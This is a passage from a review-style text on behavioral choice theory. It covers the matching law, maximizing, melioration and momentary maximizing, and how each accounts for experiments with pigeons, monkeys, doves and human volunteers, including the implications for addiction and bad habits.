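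Prelec also imagined a linear VI schedule that rewards short pauses instead of pecks. The most food a bird could get would be the same as before. If it cared only about its total food, leisure and pecking, it should peck as much as it did when pecks produced the food. That seems very unlikely, though Prelec had no data from such an experiment.

Green tried to remove the advantage of idleness with a different procedure. One key had an ordinary VR schedule. On the other, a reward became available after a certain number of pecks on either key, so resting did not bring it closer. The results, which Rachlin published in 1983, did not fit matching. According to Prelec, they did not fit maximizing either, because maximizing would have required biases between about 3.9 and 9.5 toward the VR key. This experiment is a better reply to Prelec than the argument about leisure, because it produced a departure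 from matching, but it doesn't establish that the birds maximized.

### The cost of switching

The time and effort of switching keys are harder to dismiss, because they change the feedback function itself. If a bird is slow to change keys, each reward from the VI key effectively takes more pecks. In Prelec's equations, the maximizing bias on a VR 30 schedule is √(30/c), where c is the effective number of pecks per VI reward. The bias is 5.5 if c is 1, 3.2 if c is 3, and 1.8 if c is about 9. Herrnstein and Heyman's peck counts showed a bias of 1.8. Prelec thought c was almost certainly between 1 and 10, and probably nearer 1.

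So slow switching might explain the bias in pecks, but only if the loss from switching is near the top of Prelec's range. It doesn't explain why the two birds earned no more when the VI schedule improved. They were getting about 270 rewards an hour, which is what 135 pecks a minute would earn on the VR schedule alone. With c at nine and the same rate of pecking, a bird that maximized its rewards should have gained about 30 an hour when the VI schedule went from 90 to 240 an hour.

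### Maximizing over a short horizon

Pigeons might also be maximizers that care much less about later rewards than about immediate ones. In VI–VR choice, a bird that checks the VI key too often collects waiting food sooner but loses some food later. *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) took this view and concluded that matching and maximizing are compatible descriptions.

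Prelec had already objected that discounting of this kind gives up the original theory, which was about long-run totals. Loewenstein and his colleagues later showed that maximizing requires extreme assumptions to produce matching. In their proof, the chooser cares only about the immediate reward and knows nothing about the current state of the task, including its own past choices. Its best strategy is to choose at random with fixed probabilities that satisfy the matching law. They suggest that animals may fail to work out how past choices are connected to future rewards, not that animals lack memory or concern for the future.

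A maximizing theory with a short enough time horizon can therefore predict the same loss of food as the matching law. The VI–VR experiments are evidence against the claim that animals maximize total reward over a session. Herrnstein later wrote that rational choice theory fails as a description of behavior but has no equal as a guide to how one should behave.

### Monkeys that could have earned more

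In *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation*, Kubanek and Snyder (2015) reported matching that earned less than the maximum reward, in a task without a VI schedule. Two monkeys chose between a left and a right target with an eye or arm movement, and every valid choice earned some water. On average, one target gave 3 or 1.5 times as much water as the other, and the richer side changed without warning after 7 to 17 trials. Individual amounts varied so much that a single reward did not reliably show which side was richer.

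By the seventh trial after a change, the richer side's share of the monkeys' choices was about equal to its share of the total amount on offer.

| Ratio of average amounts | Richer side's share of the amounts | Choices of the richer side, one monkey | Choices of the richer side, the other monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 73.5% | 71.9% |

Kubanek and Snyder call this strict matching, but they compared choices with the amount of water available per choice (the return), whereas the matching law compares choices with the total received from each side (the income). If the richer side offers three times as much water per choice and a monkey chooses it 75% of the time, the monkey gets 90% of its water there, nine times as much as from the other side. Under the matching law this is strong undermatching, with a sensitivity of 0.5. The monkeys' behavior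 is closer to probability matching, except that their choices matched the amounts of reward rather than the probabilities.

The monkeys earned less water than they could have. Kubanek and Snyder fitted a learning model to the monkeys' choices and then adjusted it to earn as much as possible. The adjusted model chose the richer side 67.2% of the time when the reward ratio was 1.5 to 1 and 85.7% when it was 3 to 1. On a scale where random choice scores 50% and perfect knowledge of the changes scores 100%, the monkeys scored 59.4% and the adjusted model 68.6%. The adjusted model earned only about 6% more water than the monkeys, because random choice already earns three quarters of the possible amount.

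The model estimates each side's value from its last three outcomes and compares the two. The versions differed mainly in how sharply they responded to a difference in value. The adjusted model nearly always chose the side with the higher estimate, while the monkeys often chose the other one. A longer memory would have made little difference.

Kubanek and Snyder blame noise in the brain. Neurons that represent value fire somewhat irregularly, so the brain has to average over many of them to tell two similar values apart. In their simulation, comparing values as sharply as the monkeys did took at least 77 independent neurons, while the adjusted model needed at least 6,651. A comparison nine times as sharp therefore takes 86 times as many neurons, which implies that the number needed grows roughly with the square of the sharpness, more slowly than the exponential growth they describe.

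Several thousand neurons is not many for a monkey's brain, though the real requirement would be higher because neurons aren't fully independent and the simulation left out other sources of noise. The monkeys could also tell a 105-millisecond opening of the water valve from a 95-millisecond one, so they had no trouble noticing the amounts. Kubanek and Snyder acknowledge that the apparent noise might come from deliberate exploration or some other strategy. Exploration is plausible here because the better side changes every dozen trials or so.

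### Teaching pigeons to maximize

Heyman and Tanz (1995), in *How to Teach a Pigeon to Maximize Overall Reinforcement Rate*, rewarded pigeons for not matching. After every peck, they calculated how the bird had divided its last 360 pecks. A peck could earn food only if this division differed from the scheduled reward proportions by at least a set amount, which they gradually increased.

The birds moved away from matching when the experimenters required a small departure from it. When the experimenters required a larger departure, the birds earned less and less food and eventually stopped pecking.

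In a second experiment, the light in the chamber was white when the bird's recent pecks met the requirement and blue when they didn't. With this signal, Heyman and Tanz could push the birds away from matching with no apparent limit. Total reward, rather than the relative reward from each key, now predicted the birds' choices.

Pigeons can therefore divide their pecks in other ways, even though they failed to do so without the light. Without it, a bird would have had to connect its food to a running average of several hundred pecks. The light showed the bird at once whether its recent pecks had met the requirement. The chooser in Loewenstein's proof lacks this kind of information about the state of the task.

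## How could animals arrive at matching?

The matching law describes where an animal's choices settle but not how they get there, and a pigeon probably isn't calculating ratios of pecks and grain. Psychologists have proposed two simple processes that could lead to matching. In melioration, which Herrnstein and William Vaughan set out in 1980, an animal shifts its time toward whichever option has recently given more reward for the time spent there. In momentary maximizing, an idea associated with Charles Shimp's work in the 1960s, an animal always chooses the option most likely to be rewarded at that moment.

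### Melioration step by step

A meliorating animal compares returns, which Herrnstein and Vaughan called local rates of reinforcement. It shifts some of its time from the option with the lower return to the one with the higher. This may change both returns, so the animal keeps comparing and adjusting. It stops when the returns are equal or when it has dropped one option altogether, and either outcome satisfies the matching law.

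In 1987 Vaughan and Herrnstein wrote this as an equation, which Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, restates:

dp1/dt = f(v1 − v2).

Here p1 is the share of choices going to option 1, v1 and v2 are the two returns, and f is any function that is zero when the returns are equal and rises with the difference between them. With two options and gradual change, the animal shifts toward the option with the higher return and stops when the returns are equal. The choice of f affects only how fast it shifts, so Zschache's objection that the theory stays vague until someone specifies f applies only to speed in this case.

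Suppose an animal works on the VI 2.25-minute and VI 4.5-minute schedules from Herrnstein's first experiment. It visits both keys often enough to collect nearly all the food, 26.7 rewards an hour from the first and 13.3 from the second. After each session, it shifts time to the key with the higher return, by 0.2 percentage points for every reward per hour of difference between the two returns.

| Session | Share of time on the richer key | Rewards per hour spent on the richer key | Rewards per hour spent on the poorer key |
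|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 55% | 48.2 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 59% | 45.2 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 63% | 42.1 | 36.3 |
| 10 | 66% | 40.2 | 39.5 |

The steps shrink as the returns converge. The animal ends up spending two thirds of its time on the richer key, at which point both returns are 40 rewards an hour. It never needs to know its total income or the schedules.

Suppose the same animal now works on two VR schedules that reward an average of one in 50 pecks and one in 200. At 4,000 pecks an hour, the keys yield 80 and 20 rewards per hour spent on each, however the animal divides its time. It therefore shifts 12 percentage points toward the better key after every session, from 50% to 62%, 74%, 86% and 98%, and then to 100%. The matching equation alone allows exclusive choice of either key, but melioration rules out settling on the worse one, provided the animal occasionally samples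 the better one.

### Stable resting points and poor ones

A point of equal returns is stable if using one option more makes it worse relative to the other, as happens on VI schedules. If the animal in the table overshot to 75%, the richer key would return 35.6 rewards an hour and the poorer one 53.3, so the animal would shift back toward the poorer key.

This process includes no search for the highest total. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein uses the example of a tennis player to illustrate the problem. The player's opponent has come to the net, and the player can lob the ball over the opponent or hit a passing shot. A lob wins the point 90% of the time if it is a complete surprise and 10% if the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40% of the time as a complete surprise and 30% when fully expected. If the opponent's expectations follow the player's recent shots, the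 chances of winning the point are as follows.

| Share of lobs | Chance that a lob wins | Chance that a passing shot wins | Points per 100 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 59% | 34% | 43.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 42.5 |
| 67% | 37% | 37% | 36.7 |
| 80% | 26% | 38% | 28.4 |

The player wins the most points with about 39% lobs. But at that mixture a lob is still far more likely to win than a passing shot, so a meliorating player lobs more. This makes every lob less surprising, and the player settles at two thirds lobs, winning about seven fewer points per 100 shots. If the player then tries fewer lobs, lobs start to look better again, and the player returns to the same poor mixture.

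Some points of equal returns are unstable. Suppose an activity gets more rewarding with practice, so that its return is 20 when a person never does it and rises steadily to 80 when the person does nothing else. The alternative always returns 50. The returns are equal when the person divides their time evenly, but under melioration a small shift in either direction grows. Someone who starts by spending 55% of their time on the practiced activity ends up doing only that and getting 80. Someone who starts at 45% gives it up and gets 50.

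Herrnstein describes two pigeons in his VI–VR work with Gene Heyman that shifted their time in the way the tennis example predicts and earned less food as a result. When one condition began, the birds were spending a quarter or less of their time on the option whose timer ran continuously, which was close to the best division for earning food. Melioration predicted that they would move nearly all their time there. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they drifted in that direction while their earnings fell almost steadily. By Herrnstein's account, they lost more than a third of their food by matching.

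He also cites Alasdair Houston's finding that pied wagtails, small birds that feed around Oxford, get their food on a schedule much like this one. They spent too much time on the source they needed to check only occasionally.

### Vaughan's experiment

Matching on its own is poor evidence for melioration. As *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out, melioration comes directly from the matching law, so it was bound to predict the settled behavior researchers already knew about. A better test is which activity animals shift their time toward when their current division of time is no longer an equilibrium.

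Vaughan published such a test in 1981, in *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*. He split the experiment into four-minute periods. How a pigeon divided its time between two keys in one period determined the reward rates on both keys in the next. This let Vaughan choose the returns for each division of time, which an experimenter can't do with ordinary schedules.

In the first condition, all the theories predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key. Vaughan then changed the reward rates so that their predictions differed. Melioration predicted that the birds would shift to spending between 75% and 87.5% of their time on the right key, even though this would get them less food overall.

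This arrangement is possible because both returns can fall while one stays ahead of the other. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Share of time on the right key | Rewards per hour spent on the left key | Rewards per hour spent on the right key | Total rewards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 110 | 102 |
| 50% | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A bird that compares the keys will keep moving right until it reaches 80%, but one that compares its total income before and after each move will go back.

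Vaughan's pigeons spent more time on the key with the higher return, even though they got less food overall by doing so. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that pigeons maximize their total food over a session. Some of the arguments about VI–VR experiments also don't apply here, because the two keys did not have to differ in the kind of work they rewarded.

Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated Vaughan's experiment to fill two gaps. He had not shown that the birds' preference would reverse when the conditions did, so something other than the returns, such as a growing preference for one side, might have contributed to the shift. He had also not reported how choice changed within a session, and melioration is a theory about fairly short stretches of time. They put pigeons through the conditions repeatedly and analyzed their choices within sessions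 as well as overall.

Most of the pigeons followed the changes in the returns each time. The data within sessions also suggested that pigeons give more time to the key that is currently richer, even when this reduces the total food they get, provided they can tell that the returns differ. That condition is reasonable, but it needs an independent measure of what a bird can tell apart. Otherwise a defender of melioration could explain away any pigeon that failed to shift by saying it hadn't noticed the difference.

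In the same journal, Alsop responded to the replication with *Comment on Bland, Cowie, Elliffe, and Podlesnik (2018)* (2018), and the replication team followed with *Dependent scheduling and evidence for melioration* (2019). Under dependent scheduling, as in Mazur's 1981 experiment, an uncollected reward on one key holds up the rewards on the other. This keeps the rewards a bird obtains close to the proportions the experimenter has planned. It also gives the bird a reason unrelated to comparing returns to visit the poorer key, which could complicate a test of melioration.

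Undermatching is also hard for melioration to explain. An animal that undermatches still gets a higher return on the richer option, so melioration alone would keep shifting its effort there until it reached strict matching. The animal might stop early because it can't detect small differences in return, but then an animal that began with nearly all its effort on the richer option should also stop early, and overmatch. The theory needs an added source of error that pulls choices toward an even split wherever the animal starts.

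### Momentary maximizing

The rival theory explains matching without assuming that animals compare average returns. *Choice*, Mazur's textbook chapter, illustrates the theory with a game in which a player opens one of two doors on each trial. Before every trial, there is a 10% chance that a dollar appears behind door 1 and a 20% chance that one appears behind door 2. A dollar stays until the player opens that door, and neither door can hold more than one.

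The player should open door 2 on the first two trials, since it has a 20% chance of holding a dollar each time, compared with 10% and then 19% for door 1. By the third trial, door 1 has had three chances to receive a dollar. The probability that it holds one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so the player should switch. Door 2 is then the better choice again, and the best sequence is 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, repeating.

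This player chooses door 2 on 67% of trials. Over a cycle of three trials, door 2 pays an average of 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56 dollars, where the 0.36 comes from the turn on which the door has had two chances to fill. Door 1 pays an average of 0.271 dollars. Door 2 therefore supplies 67.4% of the money, so the player matches almost exactly without tracking returns or trying to match. The pattern earns 27.7 dollars per 100 trials, slightly more than the 26.5 a player would earn by choosing with the best weighted coin at the same odds.

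A pigeon could behave this way without calculating probabilities, by comparing how long ago it last pecked each key. In 1983 John Hinson and John Staddon recorded these times for pigeons pecking at two VI keys. If key 1 sets up rewards three times as often as key 2, key 2 is more likely to yield a reward once it has gone unpecked more than three times as long as key 1. Their pigeons followed this rule on a majority of responses, though they were far from perfect.

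The size of the majority matters because, in the door game, a player who ignored the past and chose door 2 at random on two thirds of trials would still agree with the momentary maximizer about 52% of the time. Other studies of the order of choices have had mixed results. According to *Choice*, Shimp in 1966 and Alan Silberberg and colleagues in 1978 found the predicted kind of pattern, but John Nevin in 1969 and Heyman in 1979 did not.

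### From four minutes to six seconds

Vaughan's result fits melioration, but a momentary maximizer might have behaved the same way. The reward rates stayed fixed for four minutes at a time, so a bird's pecks could not change them until the next period. Within a period, one key produced rewards more often than the other, and both theories predict that the bird would favor that key.

Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, distinguished between the theories by shortening the periods. Their pigeons worked through eight phases, four with four-minute periods, as in one of Vaughan's conditions, and four with six-second periods. Within each set of four, the phases differed in the reward rates that a given division of choices produced.

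With four-minute periods, the results resembled Vaughan's and seemed to fit melioration. With six-second periods, they were consistent with momentary maximizing, which Silberberg and Ziriax call molecular maximizing, but not with melioration, matching or long-run maximizing. The researchers also programmed simulated birds to follow a momentary-maximizing rule, and these made similar choices to the real pigeons with both period lengths.

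The experiment is strong evidence against melioration as a complete account of choice. The pigeons may average their returns over much longer than six seconds, but an animal that does so should still stop shifting its choices only when its long-run returns are equal, and the birds' choices did not match. Melioration might fit the results if the birds averaged over a very short time, but it would then be hard to distinguish from momentary maximizing. The experiment is weaker evidence for the rule in the simulation. Staddon objected in 1988, in an abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Quasi-dynamic choice models*, that theories in the form of computer programs are hard to evaluate.

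### Doves on two keys

An experiment with Barbary doves only partly supported momentary maximizing. In *Foraging in the Barbary Dove*, Wynne (1986) had doves peck two keys that each made food available after an interval. The intervals were highly variable in some conditions, less variable in others and regular in the rest. The doves stayed longer at the better key. Their visits to the poorer key lasted longer than the instantaneous visits predicted by a model of the most efficient foraging.

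Wynne then tested both theories on the order of the pecks. The doves generally did not peck wherever food was most likely at that moment, but their first peck after a switch was well timed. A changeover delay made the test hard to interpret. The doves may have used elapsed time to decide when to switch keys, but not to place every peck.

He found no support for melioration, but he defined it as the idea that the proportion of past rewards from each key controls the proportion of later pecks. An animal could follow that rule by tracking how much food came from each key, regardless of how much time it had spent there. Herrnstein and Vaughan's theory depends on the food obtained per unit of time spent on each key, so the results from the doves count more against the rule he tested than against melioration itself.

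### Telling the accounts apart

The two theories sometimes predict different overall splits of choices, as they do for the VI-like and VR-like options that Prelec compared. On two VI schedules, both predict splits so close to matching that researchers have to look at individual choices to tell the theories apart.

Under momentary maximizing, an animal should become more likely to switch the longer it has stayed at one key, because the chance of food at the other key keeps growing. Melioration makes no prediction about the order of choices. In the door game, a meliorating player could open door 2 on two thirds of trials in a regular pattern, at random or in long runs. So a regular order supports momentary maximizing, and a random order rules it out without establishing melioration.

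The period over which an animal averages its returns matters just as much, and *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes that melioration doesn't specify one. Its simulations used windows of 15, 30 and 60 time units. Zschache instead had simulated players average every reward they had received from an option, so old experience wore off slowly. If 40% of the first 1,000 choices of an option are rewarded and the rate then drops to 20%, the player's average is still 30% after another 1,000 choices of it. An animal that averaged this way would struggle with repeated reversals like those in Bland's experiment.

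If the window is too short, the pigeon's comparison of the two keys will be mostly noise. A pigeon that gets food on average once per 100 pecks would find none in more than half of its 60-peck samples. The window has to be long enough to contain several rewards and short enough for the pigeon to notice a change. Researchers who choose the window after seeing the data can make melioration fit many different results, which is a good reason to measure the window separately.

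Periods of change offer the best chance to tell these explanations apart. After the schedules change, an animal with a long window should keep its old preference for a while and then drift toward the option with the higher return. With a short window, its preference should shift sooner and fluctuate more. A momentary maximizer should adjust the timing of its switches as soon as it has learned the new odds, but that learning also takes time, so slow change alone isn't evidence for melioration. The pigeons that drifted for weeks toward less food did not turn back as their total fell. To find out whether they were comparing returns or timing individual visits, researchers would need the order of their pecks during those weeks as well as the daily shares.

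## Do people give up reward in the same way?

People often give up reward in the same way, at least in laboratory tasks where choosing the option with the larger immediate reward reduces later rewards. In the simplest of these tasks, a person who always chooses that option earns two thirds of the possible total, and many people choose it almost every time. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) estimates that pigeons and rats lose a similar share, a quarter to a third of the available reward, when choosing between VI and VR schedules. People lose much less when they can easily see how their choices affect later rewards.

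### Internalities

In economics, an externality is an effect of one person's choice on other people, such as smoke from a factory. Herrnstein and his colleagues applied the idea to a single person. An internality is an effect of a person's present choice on their own later rewards that they ignore or underweigh. They may not know about the effect, may not know how to respond to it, or may care too little about later rewards.

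Their example is a diner who gets free hamburger and caviar. He enjoys hamburger the same amount however often he has had it lately, but he enjoys caviar less the more often he has it. If he meliorates, picking whatever he would enjoy more right now, he will eat caviar until he enjoys it no more than hamburger. If he maximizes, he will ration caviar so that he enjoys it more when he has it.

An index, μ, measures how much weight a person gives to the later effects of a choice. At μ = 0 the person meliorates, and at μ = 1 the person maximizes. In the example, suppose with invented numbers that hamburger is always worth 4 units of enjoyment, while caviar is worth 10 units to someone who never eats it and 0.8 units less for every tenth of his recent meals that were caviar.

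| Weight on later effects (μ) | Share of meals that are caviar | Enjoyment from a caviar meal | Average enjoyment per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 7.0 | 5.13 |

The meliorating diner averages 4 units a meal, the same as he would get from hamburger alone, so the free caviar gains him nothing. If he gave later effects even half their proper weight, he would recover nearly 90% of the loss.

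Some internalities affect both options, as in Loewenstein's model of addiction. When someone works too many evenings, their home life gets worse, so the office looks better by comparison and they spend even more time there.

### The quicker key

Herrnstein, Drazen Prelec and William Vaughan tested this in 1986 with 17 volunteers, who earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys. After each press they had to wait before pressing again, and the wait was always two seconds shorter for one key than for the other. But both waits grew by 0.4 seconds for each of the last ten presses that had been on the quicker key.

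Each press of the quicker key therefore saved two seconds but added a total of four, spread over ten waits. Always pressing the slower key meant waiting four seconds each time, while always pressing the quicker key meant waiting six. Ignoring the time it takes to press, someone would earn $3 in the ten paid minutes with the slower key and $2 with the quicker one, so pure melioration would earn someone 67% of the maximum.

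None of the 17 people maximized their reward. All but one pressed the quicker key more often than the slower one, and more than 40% chose it at least 90% of the time. Some continued for several sessions, and Herrnstein reports no systematic change in their choices. He and his colleagues had also tried the task themselves and found a two-second difference hard to ignore.

The volunteers had 100 practice presses and knew that finishing more trials would earn them more, but nobody told them how the waits worked. The result shows that people can settle into a pattern of choices that earns them less, but not whether they failed to notice the internality or noticed it and couldn't resist the shorter wait.

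### The money machine

In 1993, Herrnstein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with five experiments, using six procedures in all. In most of them, people worked a "money machine" on a computer screen. Pressing the left or right arrow key dropped a coin from the left or right hopper, and the person kept the coin. The coin's value, or the time it took to fall, depended on how the person had divided recent choices.

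The researchers scored people's choices on a scale from 0 at the division that melioration predicts to 1 at the division that earns the most:

maximization index = 1 − |best share − actual share| / |best share − melioration share|.

This index measures choices, so it only indirectly reflects μ, the weight a person gives to later effects. Middle scores are hard to interpret because someone who chose by coin toss would also tend to score in the middle.

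People did worse when coin values depended on more of their past choices. In the first experiment, with 64 people, the values depended on the last 6 choices for half the group and the last 20 for the other half. The average index was 0.81 with the shorter history and 0.67 with the longer one. Both are well above the 0.45 expected from choosing by coin toss, and people improved during the session. An on-screen arrow that tracked their recent choices made no significant difference.

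The second experiment used payoffs like those of caviar and hamburger, and its 16 participants did worse. They scored 0.53 with the shorter history and 0.27 with the longer one in their first session, and about 0.50 with either in their second. All of these scores are below the 0.60 they would have got by tossing a coin.

The remaining experiments included versions of the 1986 task, in which the tempting option was always better by a fixed amount and choosing it every time earned two thirds of the maximum. Herrnstein and colleagues report people's choices but not their earnings, but their payoff formulas can be used to estimate what someone who chose like the average member of each group would have earned.

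| What differed between the options, and other conditions | Average share of choices on the tempting option | Approximate earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Coin value, last 10 choices count | 31% | 90% |
| Speed, last 10 choices count | 78% | 72% |
| Speed, last 10 choices count (repeated with new people) | 85% | 70% |
| Speed, last 3 choices count | 46% | 81% |
| Speed, no hint | 86% | 70% |
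| Speed, vague hint | 73% | 73% |
| Speed, explicit hint | 40% | 83% |

People gave up much less reward when the options differed in coin value instead of speed. Coin values appeared on the screen as numbers, while people had to judge the waits for themselves. People also benefit from a shorter wait at once but can't spend the money until later. The difference between value and speed disappeared when the researchers used payoffs that crossed, so that neither option was always better. People then divided their choices about evenly in both cases.

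To test whether impatience was to blame, the researchers had 64 people play one session in which each falling coin earned them a cent and another in which it cost them a cent. When coins cost money, impatience would help, because the best strategy was to choose the quicker coin every time, which slowed down all the later ones. People came slightly closer to the best strategy in that session than in the other, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Impatience may have contributed, but probably not much.

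Instructions had a larger effect. In the last experiment, 12 people got no hint, 12 got a hint that repeated choices might change the speed of payment, and 12 were told explicitly which option sped up both payments and which slowed them down. Nobody maximized without a hint. One person came close with the vague hint and three came close with the explicit instructions, though two others in that last group still meliorated.

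Some people who ignored the explicit hint said they hadn't believed it, or had stopped believing it after seeing the results of their choices. Others could state a good strategy afterward even though they had chosen badly on more than a quarter of the late trials. In the group with the vague hint, the share of tempting choices rose from 58% in the first two thirds of the session to 73% in the last third, so these people got worse with experience. The four researchers disagreed about whether the experiment favored an explanation based on understanding or one based on motivation.

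### Practice and feedback

In *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, Tunney and Shanks (2002) reported four experiments on the same kind of conflict. People maximized when the options differed in the size of the payoff but meliorated when they differed in the probability of a payoff. Practice without payment overcame this tendency to meliorate. According to a later summary of the experiments, the tendency was also weaker when people faced losses instead of gains.

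This is good evidence that melioration isn't a fixed habit of human choice. People can see a change in the size of a payoff immediately, but they notice a change in its probability only after many choices. They also have less reason to chase immediate payoffs during unpaid practice, so they are freer to explore.

A companion paper, *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, 2002), tests probability matching in a task where choices don't affect the odds. With large incentives, regular feedback and extensive training, many participants learned to choose the better option every time. Melioration also predicts this, so the result is evidence only against probability matching as a fixed habit.

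Feedback has been less effective when there is an internality. In *Melioration Despite More Information*, Neth, Sims and Gray used probabilistic payoffs based on Tunney and Shanks's experiments. The tempting option was always about 33 percentage points more likely to pay than the other, but choosing it lowered the chance of payment by about 6.7 percentage points on each of the next ten choices, for a total expected loss of two thirds of a payment. The researchers told people every 10 or 100 choices how much they could have earned, but nobody adopted a maximizing strategy.

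The same researchers then tested feedback about future earnings in *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (2006). Thirty students made 800 choices, earning two cents per success. Every ten choices, two of the three groups saw what they could expect to earn if they continued as before and what they could earn with the best strategy. One group's forecast covered the next 20 choices, and the other's covered the rest of the session.

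| Forecast | Choices of the option that earns more overall | Average earnings | People who clearly favored that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | $7.27 | 1 of 10 |
| Next 20 choices | 46.3% | $7.81 | 2 of 10 |
| Rest of the session | 55.2% | $8.18 | 3 of 10 |

Always choosing the better long-run option would have earned an expected $10.67, and always choosing the tempting one $5.33. The averages rose with more feedback, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and at least half of each group meliorated. Three people in the last group found the best strategy within about 80 choices and mostly stayed with it. The forecasts showed people that a better strategy existed but not what it was, so this is a weaker test of knowledge than the explicit hint.

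### How hard the task is to learn

In *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), Sims, Neth and colleagues argued that people may meliorate because they are trying to earn as much as possible and don't yet know how the task works. Twelve students made 800 choices under the same payoffs and earned $7.72 on average. Seven significantly favored the tempting option, three favored the other, and two favored neither.

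The researchers then asked what an ideal learner would have concluded from each student's experience. Their model began with many possible rules and updated the probability of each as evidence came in. It had to infer how many past choices mattered, which sequences were equivalent, and how often each option was rewarded in each situation. Ten choices between two options can occur in 1,024 sequences, but the rewards depended only on how many times the student chose each option.

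After 400 choices, the model would have predicted for about half the students that always taking the tempting option would earn the most. For most of the session, students with more evidence for maximizing, according to the model, went on to maximize more, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9. Twenty-four simulated learners that made their own choices also favored the tempting option.

A learner that chose at random would need more than 20,000 choices to discover that maximizing was better. Random choices keep the recent mixture near half and half, where the tempting option is rewarded 67% of the time and the other 33%. The learner hardly ever makes ten choices of the same kind in a row, so it sees little of what either pure strategy would bring. Choosing the better long-run option 75% of the time doesn't help, because the occasional tempting choice is then rewarded even more often.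 A learner that instead repeated its last choice 75% of the time would make longer runs of each option and could understand the task in about 800 choices, but nothing in the task would lead it to explore this way.

This account fits several of the earlier results. The simulated learner was about 100 times faster when only the last five choices counted instead of the last ten, and people also maximize more when the history is shorter. The account also fits Tunney and Shanks's contrast between reward size and reward probability, since learning about probabilities takes more evidence.

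But whether melioration is rational here depends on what the learner assumes at the start. The model initially gave no special weight to the possibility that a simple count of recent choices mattered, although a person might guess this quickly. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that other starting assumptions would change the predictions and that people with useful biases might outperform their model. Even when they built the importance of the count into the model, it needed several thousand choices to learn the payoffs accurately.

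The estimate of 20,000 choices also doesn't apply to the 1986 task, where chance played no part in the waits. Anyone who pressed the slower key ten times in a row would have seen its wait fall to four seconds. Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for melioration there, and weaker still for people who received the explicit hint, unless they had good reason to doubt it. The experiments suggest that difficulty in learning explains much of human melioration, but perhaps not all of it.

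### People on ordinary concurrent schedules

People may also score between melioration and maximizing because they respond only weakly to differences in reward, as they often do on ordinary concurrent schedules. *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice* reanalyzed 311 data sets from 25 studies that used VI schedules. It confirmed that people's choices often depart from what the programmed reward rates predict, but attributed much of the apparent difference between people and other animals to the studies' methods.

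In *Undermatching in humans to amount of reinforcement*, Bangert, Green and colleagues made their procedure as similar as possible to an animal experiment. They gave no verbal instructions, trained people step by step to press a key, and required a further response to collect each reward. People undermatched to the amount of reward, as animals do. Low sensitivity in people therefore doesn't have to mean that they choose by a different rule from animals, though the instructions they receive and their guesses about an experiment can easily affect the result.

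Sensitivity also varies between people. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* describes a card game in which two decks give large wins but lose money overall, and two give smaller wins but make money. People who kept playing badly over 200 trials were less sensitive than successful players to the size of wins and losses in a separate card task, but not to how often they occurred. This counts against the idea that poor players are unusually attracted to large rewards.

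In the 1986 task, weak sensitivity to the difference in waits would have raised a person's earnings. Someone who ignored the difference and chose at random would have earned 80% of the maximum, compared with 67% for someone who always responded to it. An even split of choices is therefore poor evidence that a person took the internality into account.

### Addiction and bad habits

In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) proposed that the same process explains many habits people regret. They focused on "distributed choices", which people make a little at a time, such as how much to exercise, save, gamble or work. Alcoholism, for example, can develop through many decisions to drink, each with a small effect on later life. A person who compares only the current rewards of drinking and not drinking will overlook the total effect.

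The theory also predicts that people will do too little of activities that improve with practice, such as exercise for someone who is out of shape. It therefore accounts for more bad habits than explanations based only on the pleasure of a drug.

The experiments support part of this account by showing that people can persist in choices that lower their total reward even without a craving, and that they are more likely to do so when the losses build up slowly. Sims and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Gene Heyman and a colleague in which people recovering from drug addiction favored the tempting option more than a comparison group did. But this difference could have existed before the drug use or resulted from it. It could also reflect a difference in learning. Sims and colleagues suggest this for a similar finding about impulsive people, who might meliorate because their choices are more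 variable and they therefore learn less about the task.

A larger difference between these tasks and addiction is that most participants didn't know how their choices affected later pay, while many smokers know that smoking is likely to harm them. Sims and colleagues argue that claims about addiction rest largely on a misreading of the laboratory results, but they don't claim to have shown that smoking is rational. It is hard to explain why someone who understands the harm smokes anyway, either with their account or with an experiment in which people meliorated because they didn't understand the task.

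The closest laboratory parallel is the group that received the explicit hint, most of whom still failed to maximize. The group had 12 people, who played for pennies for 15 minutes, and some of them doubted the hint. Hyperbolic discounting could also explain why informed smokers keep smoking, since it lets a person prefer to quit next month but still want a cigarette now. Melioration explains more convincingly how a habit grows unnoticed than why it continues once a person knows the harm.

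If that is right, warnings should help most when people don't yet see that a habit will harm them later. People who already know this may need limits on their individual choices. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as three meals a day, a nine-to-five workday and a single cocktail before supper survive partly because they set such limits.

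## How does choice change from one reward to the next?

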